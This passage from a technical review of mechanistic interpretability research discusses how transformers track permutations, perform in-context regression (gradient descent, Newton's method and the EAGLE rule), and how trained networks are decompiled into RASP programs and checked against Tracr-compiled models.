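In some scan models, linear probes could read the state in the last layer but not its parity, although the state determines the parity. This can happen if, for example, six states sit at the corners of a hexagon, alternately odd and even. A linear probe can then tell each corner from the others, but no straight line separates the odd corners from the even ones. A failed linear probe for parity therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

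Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models that they first trained to output only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the scan. Models that started from random weights always learned the scan if they were first trained to predict the next token in sequences where certain actions tended to occur together. The same training on completely random sequences made no difference. Starting with short sequences also made no difference, with two of five GPT-2 models then learning the scan and three the parity-associative algorithm. For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified the models by their pattern of errors after 10,000 training steps rather than by the full set of signatures, so the classification relies on the link between errors and internal signatures that they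 had found in other models.

The association with pretraining reversed when the task was written in English sentences. A pretrained Pythia model showed the parity-associative signature, while one trained from scratch looked more like a scan. This may be chance, since the comparison included only one model of each kind.

### A candidate that no list contained

The sequential, parallel and scan algorithms all came from earlier research. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal to solve the task by computing the parity first and scanning for the rest. A researcher whose catalog contained only the three older algorithms would probably have classified every model as a scan, because the state probe improves in the same way in both groups and patching gives the same result whenever the two answers have the same parity. The half-restored band would have looked like noise. The researcher would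 then have expected state and parity to fail at the same length, which is wrong for about half of the GPT-2 models.

The catalog was still useful here, because both parts of the new algorithm, the count and the scan, come from older entries, and the predictions for a pure scan were exact enough to reveal the deviation. The catalog lacked the combination of the two. A designer wouldn't choose that combination for three objects, because once a network has the parity at every position, it could finish with the signed count of rotations in a constant number of layers. The trained models showed the signature of a scan for that part instead, so ranking candidates by efficiency would have favored the wrong one.

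Li and colleagues call the signatures "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions for the algorithms. The main patching experiment traces only the first action, and other procedures could pass it along in the same doubling pattern. To cover other positions, Li and colleagues also deleted activations one position at a time. Every position mattered in early layers, and the important positions grew farther apart in deeper layers, as in a scan. The attention patterns of the scan models formed a tree, but with redundant and crossing branches, perhaps because several trees overlap. These results support a procedure that merges longer and longer segments, but they don't establish that each layer multiplies exactly two of them. The parity-associative account is weaker still, because comp could be a rule, a memorized table or a mixture of both. Controls are also needed to check whether an unrelated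 algorithm could pass the same tests.

### Later work on small networks

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, give a reason to doubt that networks always merge exactly two segments per layer. They trained small transformers on the 60 even permutations of five objects, where parity is no help because every product is even. The models received the correct running product at every position during training. With two, four and eight layers, they tracked about 8, 30 and 110 actions:

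| Layers | One action per layer | Pairwise scan | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | about 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | about 30 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | about 110 |

These figures rule out the possibility that the models processed one action per layer, at every depth. They also rule out a strictly pairwise scan in the two- and four-layer models, where some layers must have merged more than two segments. A transformer layer can do this because its heads can read from several positions at once. The longest sequences had 128 actions, so the figure for eight layers may partly reflect that limit.

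The sequential algorithm works when a model can write down its intermediate results. Models that He and colleagues trained to write out the running product after every action were correct at every length up to 128. Models that wrote out only every second product, or fewer, stayed at chance.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found networks that learned parity and then made little further progress. They trained five four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 permutations of five objects. At positions 17 to 100, all five models got the parity right but little else, so they chose the correct order about once in 60 attempts. Limited depth is part of the explanation, since a pairwise scan with four layers would reach only 16 actions. But a four-layer model for four objects, which they trained for five million updates, was reliable only up to position 9. On the even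 permutations of five objects, their four-layer models stayed at chance from position 17 on, whereas those of He and colleagues reached about position 30, so the training method evidently matters too.

Zhang and Li also show that parity is one case of a more general method. The 12 even permutations of four objects all have the same parity, but they fall into three classes of four, and counting without regard to order is enough to find the class of a product. A transformer trained on these permutations identified the class 99.96 percent of the time and the exact product 24.98 percent of the time, as if it guessed among the four members of the class. Class size also predicted accuracy for many other sets of actions. A catalog should therefore list "compute the part that does not depend on order, then the rest" and give parity as an example. This entry would still not cover a few of their transformers,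 which had learned classes that do depend on order.

Partial knowledge can also help to distinguish sequential tracking from a scan. A network that tracks only object A can update its record one action at a time. If A is in position 3 and the next action moves whatever is there to position 5, A is now in position 5. A scan can't combine such partial records, because knowing where each of two segments would move an object that starts in position 1 doesn't determine where both together would move it. The first segment may leave the object somewhere else. A scan can combine parities, since two odd segments make an even one. Zhang and Li prove in general which kinds of partial information are preserved under each way of combining actions.

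The networks Zhang and Li trained mostly fit this distinction. Recurrent networks, which read one action at a time and update a stored state, went through stages in which they tracked only some of the objects. On the even permutations of five objects, all six recurrent networks at first tracked just two, which leaves three possible orders for the others and an accuracy of about one third. When Zhang and Li transferred the relevant part of the stored state from one sequence to another, the predictions followed the transferred state 90 to 99.9 percent of the time over the next 50 positions. They found no such stages in 7,430 evaluations of their five-object transformers. One four-object transformer went through such a stage, but it had an added mechanism that feeds information from earlier positions back into the model. Zhang and Li present the contrast as an observation about these networks,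 and a transformer may still be able to learn such a record.

### Pretrained language models

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained specifically on permutations, and larger language models may have no hidden scan to find. In one study, He and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on the even permutations of five objects, described as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, none got more than 3 percent right (chance is 1.7 percent), even with only four rotations. With written reasoning, the largest model reached 62 percent on four rotations.

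Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied a more natural task that such models can partly solve. The text describes the contents of seven boxes, then adds, removes and moves objects, and finally asks what is in one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word before the answer predicted with almost 90 percent accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in that box. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30 percent. The model seemed to gather the relevant objects from the whole text in parallel, once the question identified the box. It had apparently not kept a record of all the boxes. It also did not work through the changes to the relevant box layer by layer, since the box's earlier contents were not readable in earlier layers than its final contents.

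This looks most like the constant-depth entry, but the procedure is different because the models retrieve objects by name and never compose the changes. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording makes this possible, since each instruction names the object it affects, while a permutation only moves whatever is in a given position. A drawback of this shortcut is that the models handle a removal by attaching a tag to the object that suppresses it as an answer for every box, not just the one it came from. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict errors that existing tests had missed, and then found them in the models' behavior.

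## Reading a numerical method from the weights before naming it

Li and colleagues began with four algorithms and checked which one each model matched. Researchers can also work in the reverse order, simplifying a network's weights until an explicit update rule remains and then comparing that rule with named methods. This is practical mainly when the layers reduce to short formulas, as in some small transformers that solve regression problems or complete matrices from numbers in the prompt. Several groups have found essentially the same rule in such networks, but they disagree about what to call it.

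### Regression in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied this with linear regression in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* For each prompt, they drew 20 hidden coefficients at random. They gave the transformer pairs of inputs and answers, then had it predict the answer for a new input. Each input x is a list of 20 numbers, and each answer y is the sum of those numbers weighted by the coefficients. The best method for this task is least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the examples. A closed formula gives these coefficients, but iterative methods such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients in the direction that reduces the error fastest, approach the same solution.

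A single attention layer can take one step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Their layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Starting from coefficients of zero, one step with step size η on N examples predicts

(η/N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new).

The products xᵢ · x_new are attention scores, and the answers yᵢ are the values. If the inputs are single numbers, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3, then the sum is 2 · 3 + 4 · 6 = 30. With η/N = 1/5, the prediction is 6, which is correct. But 1/5 is the right factor only because 1² + 2² = 5. The layer has to use the same factor for every prompt, so a single step usually gives the wrong prediction.

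### Gradient descent or Newton's method

The first published matches were to gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues report that *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) constructed a chain of layers that takes one gradient step and showed that trained transformers perform about as well as gradient descent. This did not establish that training finds the constructed weights.

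Von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights of a trained single layer directly with the constructed ones. After a correction for scale, the two sets were nearly the same, and a layer using their average had the same error. When the trained layer was applied 50 times in a row with a reduced step size, it also lowered the error just as gradient descent did.

Deeper networks did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues explained this with a variant they called GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

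x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x,

where X holds all the example inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the data vary most and so makes the spread more even, which helps gradient descent. With a separately tuned step size and γ for each of five layers, GD++ matched the trained network's predictions almost perfectly. Averaging the two sets of weights, however, now increased the error.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) supplied some of the missing evidence. It proved that the best single linear layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient to compensate for uneven data. It also described three-layer networks trained with many weights fixed at zero. The remaining weights approached a pattern that amounts to GD++ when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

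A competing proposal came from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They argued that transformers behave more like iterative Newton's method, which approximates the inverse of the matrix S = XᵀX by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM.

The difference in speed is visible with a single number. Suppose the task is to find the inverse of s = 0.1, which is 10, starting from the guess m = 1. The residual 1 − sm is then 0.9. Newton's method squares the residual at each step, while gradient descent with a step size of 1 multiplies it by 0.9:

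| Step | Newton: guess | Newton: residual | Gradient descent: guess | Gradient descent: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.66 | 2.71 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.43 | 3.44 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 8.15 | 0.19 | 4.10 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 9.66 | 0.03 | 4.69 | 0.53 |

Newton's method and gradient descent agree after one step, so studying a one-layer network could not distinguish them here. After five steps Newton's method has nearly converged, and gradient descent would need 31 steps to get as close.

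Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with ordinary softmax attention on problems with 20 coefficients and up to 40 examples. They then trained a new linear readout for each layer to get a prediction from it, and found how many steps of a known method produced the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton steps. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers. When the data varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, the network still performed like 21 Newton steps, while gradient descent needed about 2,000.

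### Matching by outputs and by weights

Fu and colleagues matched outputs, whereas von Oswald and colleagues matched both outputs and weights for a single layer. An output match shows how fast a network approaches the solution, but other methods may be equally fast. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, fitted the same network similarly. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature and typically converges much faster than gradient descent.

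They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton steps in k + 8 layers. This construction would need 29 layers for 21 steps, but the trained network had 12, so it must have reached the same accuracy in some other way, perhaps with a different implementation of Newton's method or a different algorithm. A more compact construction would not show which one the network uses. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, showed that two layers of linear attention can perform one Newton step for inverting a matrix, but this only establishes what the layers can express.

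A weight match is stronger evidence because it covers untested inputs, but it is harder to obtain. Von Oswald and colleagues had to correct for scale even with one layer, and their correction was not enough for five layers.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that any of these results apply to pretrained language models. The regression networks had trained on the same kind of prompt they were tested on, whereas language models learn to predict text and acquire in-context learning along the way. Shen and colleagues also calculated that, at the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would make more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the query and key matrices zero. The real matrices are much less sparse. The sparsity objection is fairly weak, because rotating the residual stream can make sparse matrices dense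 without changing the computation.

Shen and colleagues have a better argument, based on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result regardless of order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions on a news classification task changed when the researchers reordered the eight examples in the prompt. This counts equally against Newton's method, because S is a sum over the examples and so doesn't depend on their order either. They also found that prompting changed the model's output probabilities differently than fine-tuning by gradient descent did, and concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

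### EAGLE: from weights to an update rule

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, worked from the weights to a rule. They trained linear-attention transformers without MLPs to complete matrices with 20 rows and 20 columns, each divided into four blocks:

| | Complete columns | Incomplete columns |
|---|---|---|
| Upper rows | A (18 × 18) | C (18 × 2) |
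| Lower rows | B (2 × 18) | D (2 × 2), hidden |

The network had to fill in D, which is possible because the matrices have rank 10, meaning that all 20 rows are combinations of just ten. In a rank-one matrix with A = 2, C = 5 and B = 6, for example, the second row is three times the first, so D must be 15. Regression is a special case in which the columns of A hold the example inputs, B holds their answers, C is the new input and D is its missing answer. Half of the training matrices contained some noise, so they were only approximately low-rank.

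Lutz and colleagues trained networks under three sets of restrictions:

- **Unconstrained.** Attention has its full width and can use all the complete columns.
- **Computation-limited.** The queries and keys have only five dimensions, which makes each layer cheaper.
- **Distributed.** Several machines hold different columns of A and B, and each attention head works on the data of one machine.

Other researchers have automated the extraction of programs from networks, but Lutz and colleagues simplified the weights step by step:

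1. They reduced the number of heads per layer from eight to one, which hardly changed the error.
2. They multiplied the query matrix by the key matrix, and the value matrix by the output projection, because linear attention depends only on these products.
3. They set small entries to zero and rounded the others to a few shared values, then checked that the network still performed as well.
4. They tested whether the resulting matrices were sparse, random or of low rank.
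5. They looked at how the remaining numbers changed from layer to layer.

In the unconstrained networks, both products were almost diagonal, and three numbers were enough to describe a layer. Putting these matrices into the attention formula gives an update for each block:

A ← A − ηρ AAᵀA

B ← B − ηρ BAᵀA

C ← C − γρ AAᵀC

D ← D + γρ BAᵀC

The sign in the last line is chosen here so that D is positive. ρ is 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. In the trained networks, η was about 1 and γ about 1.9. Lutz and colleagues named the method EAGLE, for Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation.

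The small example shows what the last two lines do. Suppose γρ is 1/8. In the first layer, C falls from 5 to 5 − (2 · 2 · 5)/8 = 2.5, while D rises from 0 to (6 · 2 · 5)/8 = 7.5. The second row is three times the first, so the 2.5 left in C corresponds to the 7.5 that D still lacks, for a total of 15. When the data has no noise, every layer preserves this total. C is thus the part of the question that the network has not yet answered. Meanwhile, the updates to A and B shrink large singular values more than small ones, which makes later layers more effective in directions where A's singular values are small.

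The other networks used modified forms of the same rule. In the distributed networks, each machine updated its own columns of A and B and shared only its updates of C and D, which were averaged across machines. Each machine shared 40 numbers per layer, although the architecture would have allowed it to share everything. In the computation-limited networks, the main part of each matrix resembled SSᵀ, where S is a random matrix with perpendicular columns. Numerical analysts use such matrices to compress data before a calculation, a technique called sketching.

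Lutz and colleagues then ran the extracted algorithm alongside the trained networks and compared the activations after each layer, which is a stricter test than comparing final answers. Averaged over ten training runs, the mean squared difference was at most 0.00053 in the unconstrained setting, at most 0.00014 in the distributed setting, and far lower in the computation-limited one. The networks' own mean squared error on D was about 0.001, so the algorithm describes them well but not perfectly.

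Part of the rule comes from the architecture. A layer of linear attention always multiplies three copies of its input together, so terms such as AAᵀA were available before training. Training produced the nearly diagonal pattern and the sizes of the three numbers. Other architectures can lead to other rules. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a small transformer with linear attention and layer normalization, trained to output the least-squares estimate under a penalty that favors sparse weights. The trained model mainly used a closed formula that relies on the normalization step, along with some further mechanism that improved the fit.

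### Two names for one rule

For a single missing number, EAGLE is the same update as GD++, which von Oswald, Ahn and their colleagues had interpreted as preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues reject that name for two reasons. Gradient descent adjusts a set of coefficients, but nobody told the network that any coefficients existed, and it transforms only data. They also argue that the process is closer to the Newton–Schulz method for inverting matrices. If η = 1/3, and A is rescaled after every step so that its largest singular value is 1, the first line of the rule becomes

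A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A,

which is a standard Newton–Schulz iteration.

The argument about coefficients is not very strong. Von Oswald and colleagues had already written gradient descent as a transformation of data, and Lutz and colleagues themselves give an equivalent version of EAGLE with an explicit coefficient matrix that yields the same D at every step. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that every linear transformer of this kind maintains a set of regression coefficients at each layer, whatever its weights. Coefficients in the description therefore can't be evidence for or against gradient descent.

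The comparison with Newton–Schulz is more informative, but it covers only half of the rule, the updates to A and B. If η is zero, A and B never change, and C and D follow plain gradient descent. Either name can therefore lead a researcher to overlook part of the rule.

"Preconditioned gradient descent" suggests a fixed correction followed by steps that each remove a constant share of the error, as in the right half of the table above. In fact, the correction improves from layer to layer. Vladymyrov and colleagues kept the name but proved that, with suitable constants, GD++ needs a number of layers of order

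log κ + log log(1/ε),

where κ measures how unevenly the data are spread and ε is the permitted error. This is the rate of a second-order method. Their proof first conditions the data and takes a single gradient step at the end, so D would stay at zero until the last layer. The weights that Lutz and colleagues found change D in every layer.

The name "Newton–Schulz" suggests the method's fast convergence, but it may lead a researcher to look for an approximate inverse among the activations. None of the four blocks contains one. A probe might still compute the inverse itself from A, which would wrongly seem to confirm the label.

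Both names also suggest a general procedure that works outside the training distribution, which can be wrong for ordinary transformers. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems and then tested with a different distribution of answers. The inputs kept the same spread, so gradient descent should still have worked, but the transformer's predictions became much worse. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar collapse after moderate shifts, even though least squares stays exact under them if the linear model is correct. These results are compatible with the match that Fu and colleagues found on familiar data, but they show that such a match guarantees little about other data.

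### Predictions from the rule itself

Once researchers have the rule, they can calculate its speed without deciding what to call it. In a direction where the squared singular value of A is one tenth of the largest, each layer leaves 90 percent of C if γ = 1 and A is held fixed, so 59 percent remains after five layers. If η = 1/3, successive layers leave shares of 0.90, 0.79, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.08, so about 1 percent remains after five layers. These shares don't follow the table's squaring pattern either. If one layer leaves a share e, the next leaves (3e² + e³)/4, which is less than e².

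These figures use the constants from the convergence proof by Lutz and colleagues, in which γ is three times η. In the trained networks, γ was only about 1.9 times η. If η is in effect 1/3, then γ is about 0.63, and a layer still leaves more than a third of C even after all the singular values of A are equal. The error then shrinks by a constant factor in each later layer, without the squaring that makes second-order methods so fast. The proof therefore applies to an idealized version of the rule, and predicting how a particular trained network behaves requires its measured constants.

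The rule also predicts how changes of scale affect the network. If every entry of B is ten times as large, D should be ten times as large too, because the updates to B and D are proportional to B. Multiplying A by a constant is riskier because the trained network has fixed weights, which training has adjusted to the largest values of ‖A‖ in a typical batch, whereas the extracted algorithm recalculates ρ for each matrix. If ‖A‖ is twice that large, the first layer multiplies C by 1 − 1.9 · 4 = −6.6 in the direction that A stretches most. It also triples the largest singular value of A, so the next layer increases the error further. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training error, which they attribute to matrices with an unusually large ‖A‖.

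## Matching a network automatically against a library

Lutz and colleagues extracted EAGLE by simplifying weight matrices step by step, then compared the rule with named methods. Software can now do much of this work for small transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained network as a program, delete unnecessary lines, and replace the remaining learned parts with entries from a library wherever this preserves the network's behavior. This is the closest anyone has come to systematically matching networks against a catalog, although the library holds small operations rather than whole algorithms.

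### Programs in the shape of a transformer

The extracted programs use a dialect of RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their indices (position numbers), and builds on them with three kinds of operation:

- A **per-position operation** computes something at each position separately, like an MLP.
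- **Select** compares positions with each other and returns a table of which position reads from which, like an attention pattern.
- **Aggregate** averages the values at the selected positions, like the output of an attention head.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, give the example of a program that computes, at every position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. It comes down to three lines:

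```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
share  = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line lets each position read from itself and all earlier positions, and the third returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A transformer needs one MLP and one attention head to do this.

Their program for sorting distinct numbers needs two rounds of attention. The first counts, for each number, how many others are smaller, and the second moves the number to that position. In the list 15, 4, 9, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 4 goes first, then 9, then 15.

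*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that short RASP programs describe functions a transformer can represent easily. It conjectures that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will generalize to longer ones. If this happens because the network has learned the program, researchers should be able to find the program in the weights. The first evidence came from Weiss and colleagues, who compared the attention in their programs with that of transformers trained on the same tasks. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the similarity varied, with only a partial match for reversing a string.

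### From weights to a program

Huang and colleagues call their dialect D-RASP, for Decompiled RASP. It is closer to real transformers than the original RASP. Select returns numerical scores instead of yes or no, aggregate turns these scores into weights with softmax, and another operation, project, converts a variable into scores for the next token.

The first step is an exact translation. Each vector entering the first layer is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and each contains both parts, so the product has four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a select line with its own matrix. The rows and columns of these matrices stand for tokens or positions, whereas the network's weight matrices refer to directions in the residual stream that have no meaning by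 themselves. Rotating the residual stream would leave the new matrices unchanged. This makes the programs far easier to read than the weights, even before the library is used.

Layer normalization, the rescaling step that simple formulas for the transformer leave out, subtracts the vector's mean and then divides by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all parts of the vector at once, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a learned constant. They prove that the translation reproduces the network's outputs exactly if this replacement changes nothing. In practice, they accept the replacement if the behavior stays nearly the same.

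The translated program can be very long. For the task of naming the most frequent character in a string, a network with one layer and four heads becomes a 56-line program. Each head needs four selects and two aggregates, which makes 24 lines. The heads produce eight new variables, for a total of ten with the original two. The method treats the MLP as ten separate functions, one per variable, which adds ten lines and ten more variables. Projecting all 20 variables takes 20 lines, and a constant term and the final prediction add the last two.

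Each further layer of this kind multiplies the number of variables by ten, so a four-layer network ends with 20,000 variables. Its program has 16,201,616 lines because the selects in each layer compare every available variable with every other.

The second step is causal pruning. The software attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to keep the outputs close to the original network's while closing as many gates as possible. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. The software first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the paths that run through them, and finally individual selects, so that it never has to write out 16 million lines.

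For the most frequent character, pruning reduces both programs to three lines. With the variables renamed, they are:

```
shares     = aggregate(every position so far, token)
scores     = project(shares, same token)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The first line computes each character's share of the string, and the character with the largest share gets the highest score. So a four-layer network runs the same program as a one-layer network, which would have been hard to see from the weights.

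The third step uses the library. It contains seven kinds of matrix for select and project, including "same token", "one position back", "every k-th position" and "all positions equally". It also contains seven functions to replace MLPs, such as one that passes its input on unchanged and one that keeps only the largest entry. The software tries the matrices in a fixed order and accepts the first one that keeps agreement with the network above 95 percent of its level after pruning, without testing whether a later one would fit better. If none passes, the software rounds the matrix it was trying to replace to whole numbers where it can, and a person has to interpret the result.

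### Copying and sorting

The program for copying a list in which no token repeats consists entirely of library operations. Suppose the network has read 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, and has already written 14. The program first labels each position with the token before it, using "one position back". It then looks for a position whose label equals the current token, using "same token". The position that holds 23 has the label 14, so the program outputs 23. This mechanism is the induction head, which researchers had found by hand years earlier and the software identified here, along with both of its steps.

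For sorting, the software found a readable program but no library entries for its main parts. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, the network writes 4, 9, 10, 15. At each step, a learned matrix gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the one just written, so after 9, attention goes mostly to 10 and less to 15. A per-position function then picks the strongest candidate. When no larger number is left, attention spreads over the whole input, and the same function then ends the list.

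This is close to selection sort, the textbook method that repeatedly takes the smallest remaining item. It differs from the sorting program by Lindner and colleagues, which ranks all the numbers and moves them at once. The difference is partly due to the format, in which this network writes one number at a time. The library has no entry for "slightly larger". It has an entry for picking the strongest candidate, but that entry alone would not end the list, which is probably why it failed the test.

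Across all the published programs, the software replaced 34 percent of selects, 30 percent of projections and 19 percent of MLP functions with library entries. These figures may make the library look better than it is, because some entries seem to have been made for the benchmark. One function applies only to strings of 0s and 1s, and the entry "every third position" is what a task with three interleaved strings requires. In a program for copying a list backwards, several matrices resembled library entries, but the software replaced only one, possibly because the others treat the start marker and separator differently. So most of the matching still depends on a person recognizing the matrix by sight.

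One of the programs that needed this kind of reading checks whether brackets balance, up to four levels deep. It averages over everything so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. These shares alone don't give the number of open brackets, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as the unit for counting them. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The difference between the first two equals the start marker's share, so one bracket is open. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the difference is less than four times the start marker's share. The network contains no stack, the usual data structure for this task, so a researcher who expected one would have looked for the wrong thing.

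### What 90 percent agreement means

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's match accuracy is at least 90 percent. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. They measure it on random inputs of up to 150 tokens, although the networks were trained on inputs of at most 50 tokens.

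A 90 percent threshold for match accuracy is stricter for tasks with longer answers, because the program must agree with the network on every token of the answer. Copying a list of 100 tokens takes 101 predictions, including one for the end of the list, so 90 percent match accuracy corresponds to agreement on about 99.9 percent of single predictions if disagreements are independent. Naming the most frequent character takes one prediction, so the program can differ from the network on up to one in ten answers and still meet the threshold.

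The remaining 10 percent may contain the cases that matter most. If a network makes mistakes on 2 percent of inputs, a program that makes none will match it on 98 percent and pass easily, yet explain none of the mistakes. Library entries can improve a program's accuracy on the task more than its agreement with the network. In the copying program, they raised accuracy from 93 to 100 percent but agreement only from 92 to 94 percent.

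The threshold also does not guarantee the quality of the final, simplified program. Agreement averaged 95 percent after the library step, but it fell from 92 to 80 percent for one network that solves the interleaved task and from 94 to 86 percent for one that counts upward. The programs from other networks trained on the same two tasks stayed above 90 percent.

### Which networks could be decompiled

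Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For the languages, the network had to list all the symbols allowed to come next. A network counts as length-generalizing here if it is right on at least 90 percent of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. The results for the best network on each task were as follows:

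| | Generalized, decompiled | Generalized, not decompiled | Did not generalize, not decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The three algorithmic tasks in the last column are copying strings with repeated tokens, parity and binary addition. Huang and colleagues conclude that networks that generalize to longer inputs often run short programs, and that those that don't generalize probably rely on something messier.

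The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Some networks in the last column had not learned their task even at training length. The addition network got only 50 percent of short inputs right, and one language network got 68 percent. Another language network narrowly missed the cutoff, getting 88 percent of the longest inputs right.

The networks in the table are also the best of many. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of size and training settings and kept the network that generalized best. To see how much depends on chance, they then took one combination for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks and trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed:

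| Task | Generalized | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Counting upward | 1 | 1 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 |

Whether a network generalizes usually matches whether it can be decompiled, but at least three networks were decompiled despite failing to generalize, and at least three others generalized but could not be decompiled. The counting task is relevant to the conjecture because it has a short program, yet nine of ten networks failed to generalize on it. The existence of a short program therefore does not ensure that training will find it.

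Where decompilation worked, the programs were fairly stable. Pruning the ten networks for the most frequent character left seven different circuits, but all ten networks gave the same program, because a program doesn't record which head or layer performs a step. Huang and colleagues also varied how strongly the software favors short programs. For 10 of 21 networks, every setting that reached 90 percent gave the same program. For 17 of the 21, including those ten, the pruned circuits were at least nested, with one containing the other.

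A network can change its algorithm during training even if results are stable across seeds. In one copying task, tokens may repeat but no pair of neighboring tokens does, so the network has to match the last two tokens to find its place. After 3,300 training steps, a network did this by scoring each token separately and adding the scores. Later, its MLP merged three neighboring tokens into a single code (16 ordinary tokens allow 4,096 such combinations), and attention compared the codes. The network was about equally accurate both times.

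### What a failure shows

Huang and colleagues plausibly regard the failures on non-generalizing networks as a finding about those networks, but a failure can have other causes. The method failed on all five languages in the middle column of the first table because the networks needed the original layer normalization. One is the bracket language with at most three levels. The method worked for two, four and twelve levels, so a short program for three certainly exists. Another forbids three zeros in a row, which a program could check by looking at the last two symbols. Either these networks use the normalization step to compute something, or they run a short program that the method can't separate from that step.

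Theory offers an explanation for the failure on a third language. A string in that language may end only if the most recent symbol other than 2 is a 0, and C-RASP, a related programming language built on counting, cannot express this rule.

Huang and colleagues also tested six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond that. They reran the first pruning stage and required agreement only on the shorter inputs. Three networks now passed, which suggests that they may have an orderly method for familiar lengths and behave erratically outside them. The other three still failed almost completely. Their computation seems to be tangled, at least in terms of this language, even where their answers are right.

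### Tests with known answers

When a method extracts a program from a trained network, nobody has the correct program to compare it with. Lindner and colleagues addressed this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Tracr translates each select and aggregate into an attention head and each per-position operation into an MLP, arranges them in layers, and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. A researcher can then check whether an interpretability method recovers the original program from the compiled transformer.

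*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tested a method for finding which parts of the attention heads belong to the circuit in four compiled networks, including one for sorting and one for reversing a list. The method separated these parts from the rest perfectly, scoring 1.0, where guessing would score 0.5. But the inputs had at most six tokens, and finding the active parts is easier than finding the algorithm. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) attempts the harder problem of recovering the RASP program itself.

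Success on compiled networks is weak evidence of success on trained ones, which rarely store their variables so neatly. Lindner and colleagues themselves call these tests a "minimum bar". Tracr also leaves out layer normalization, so tests on its networks could not have revealed the obstacle that stopped Huang and colleagues on five languages.

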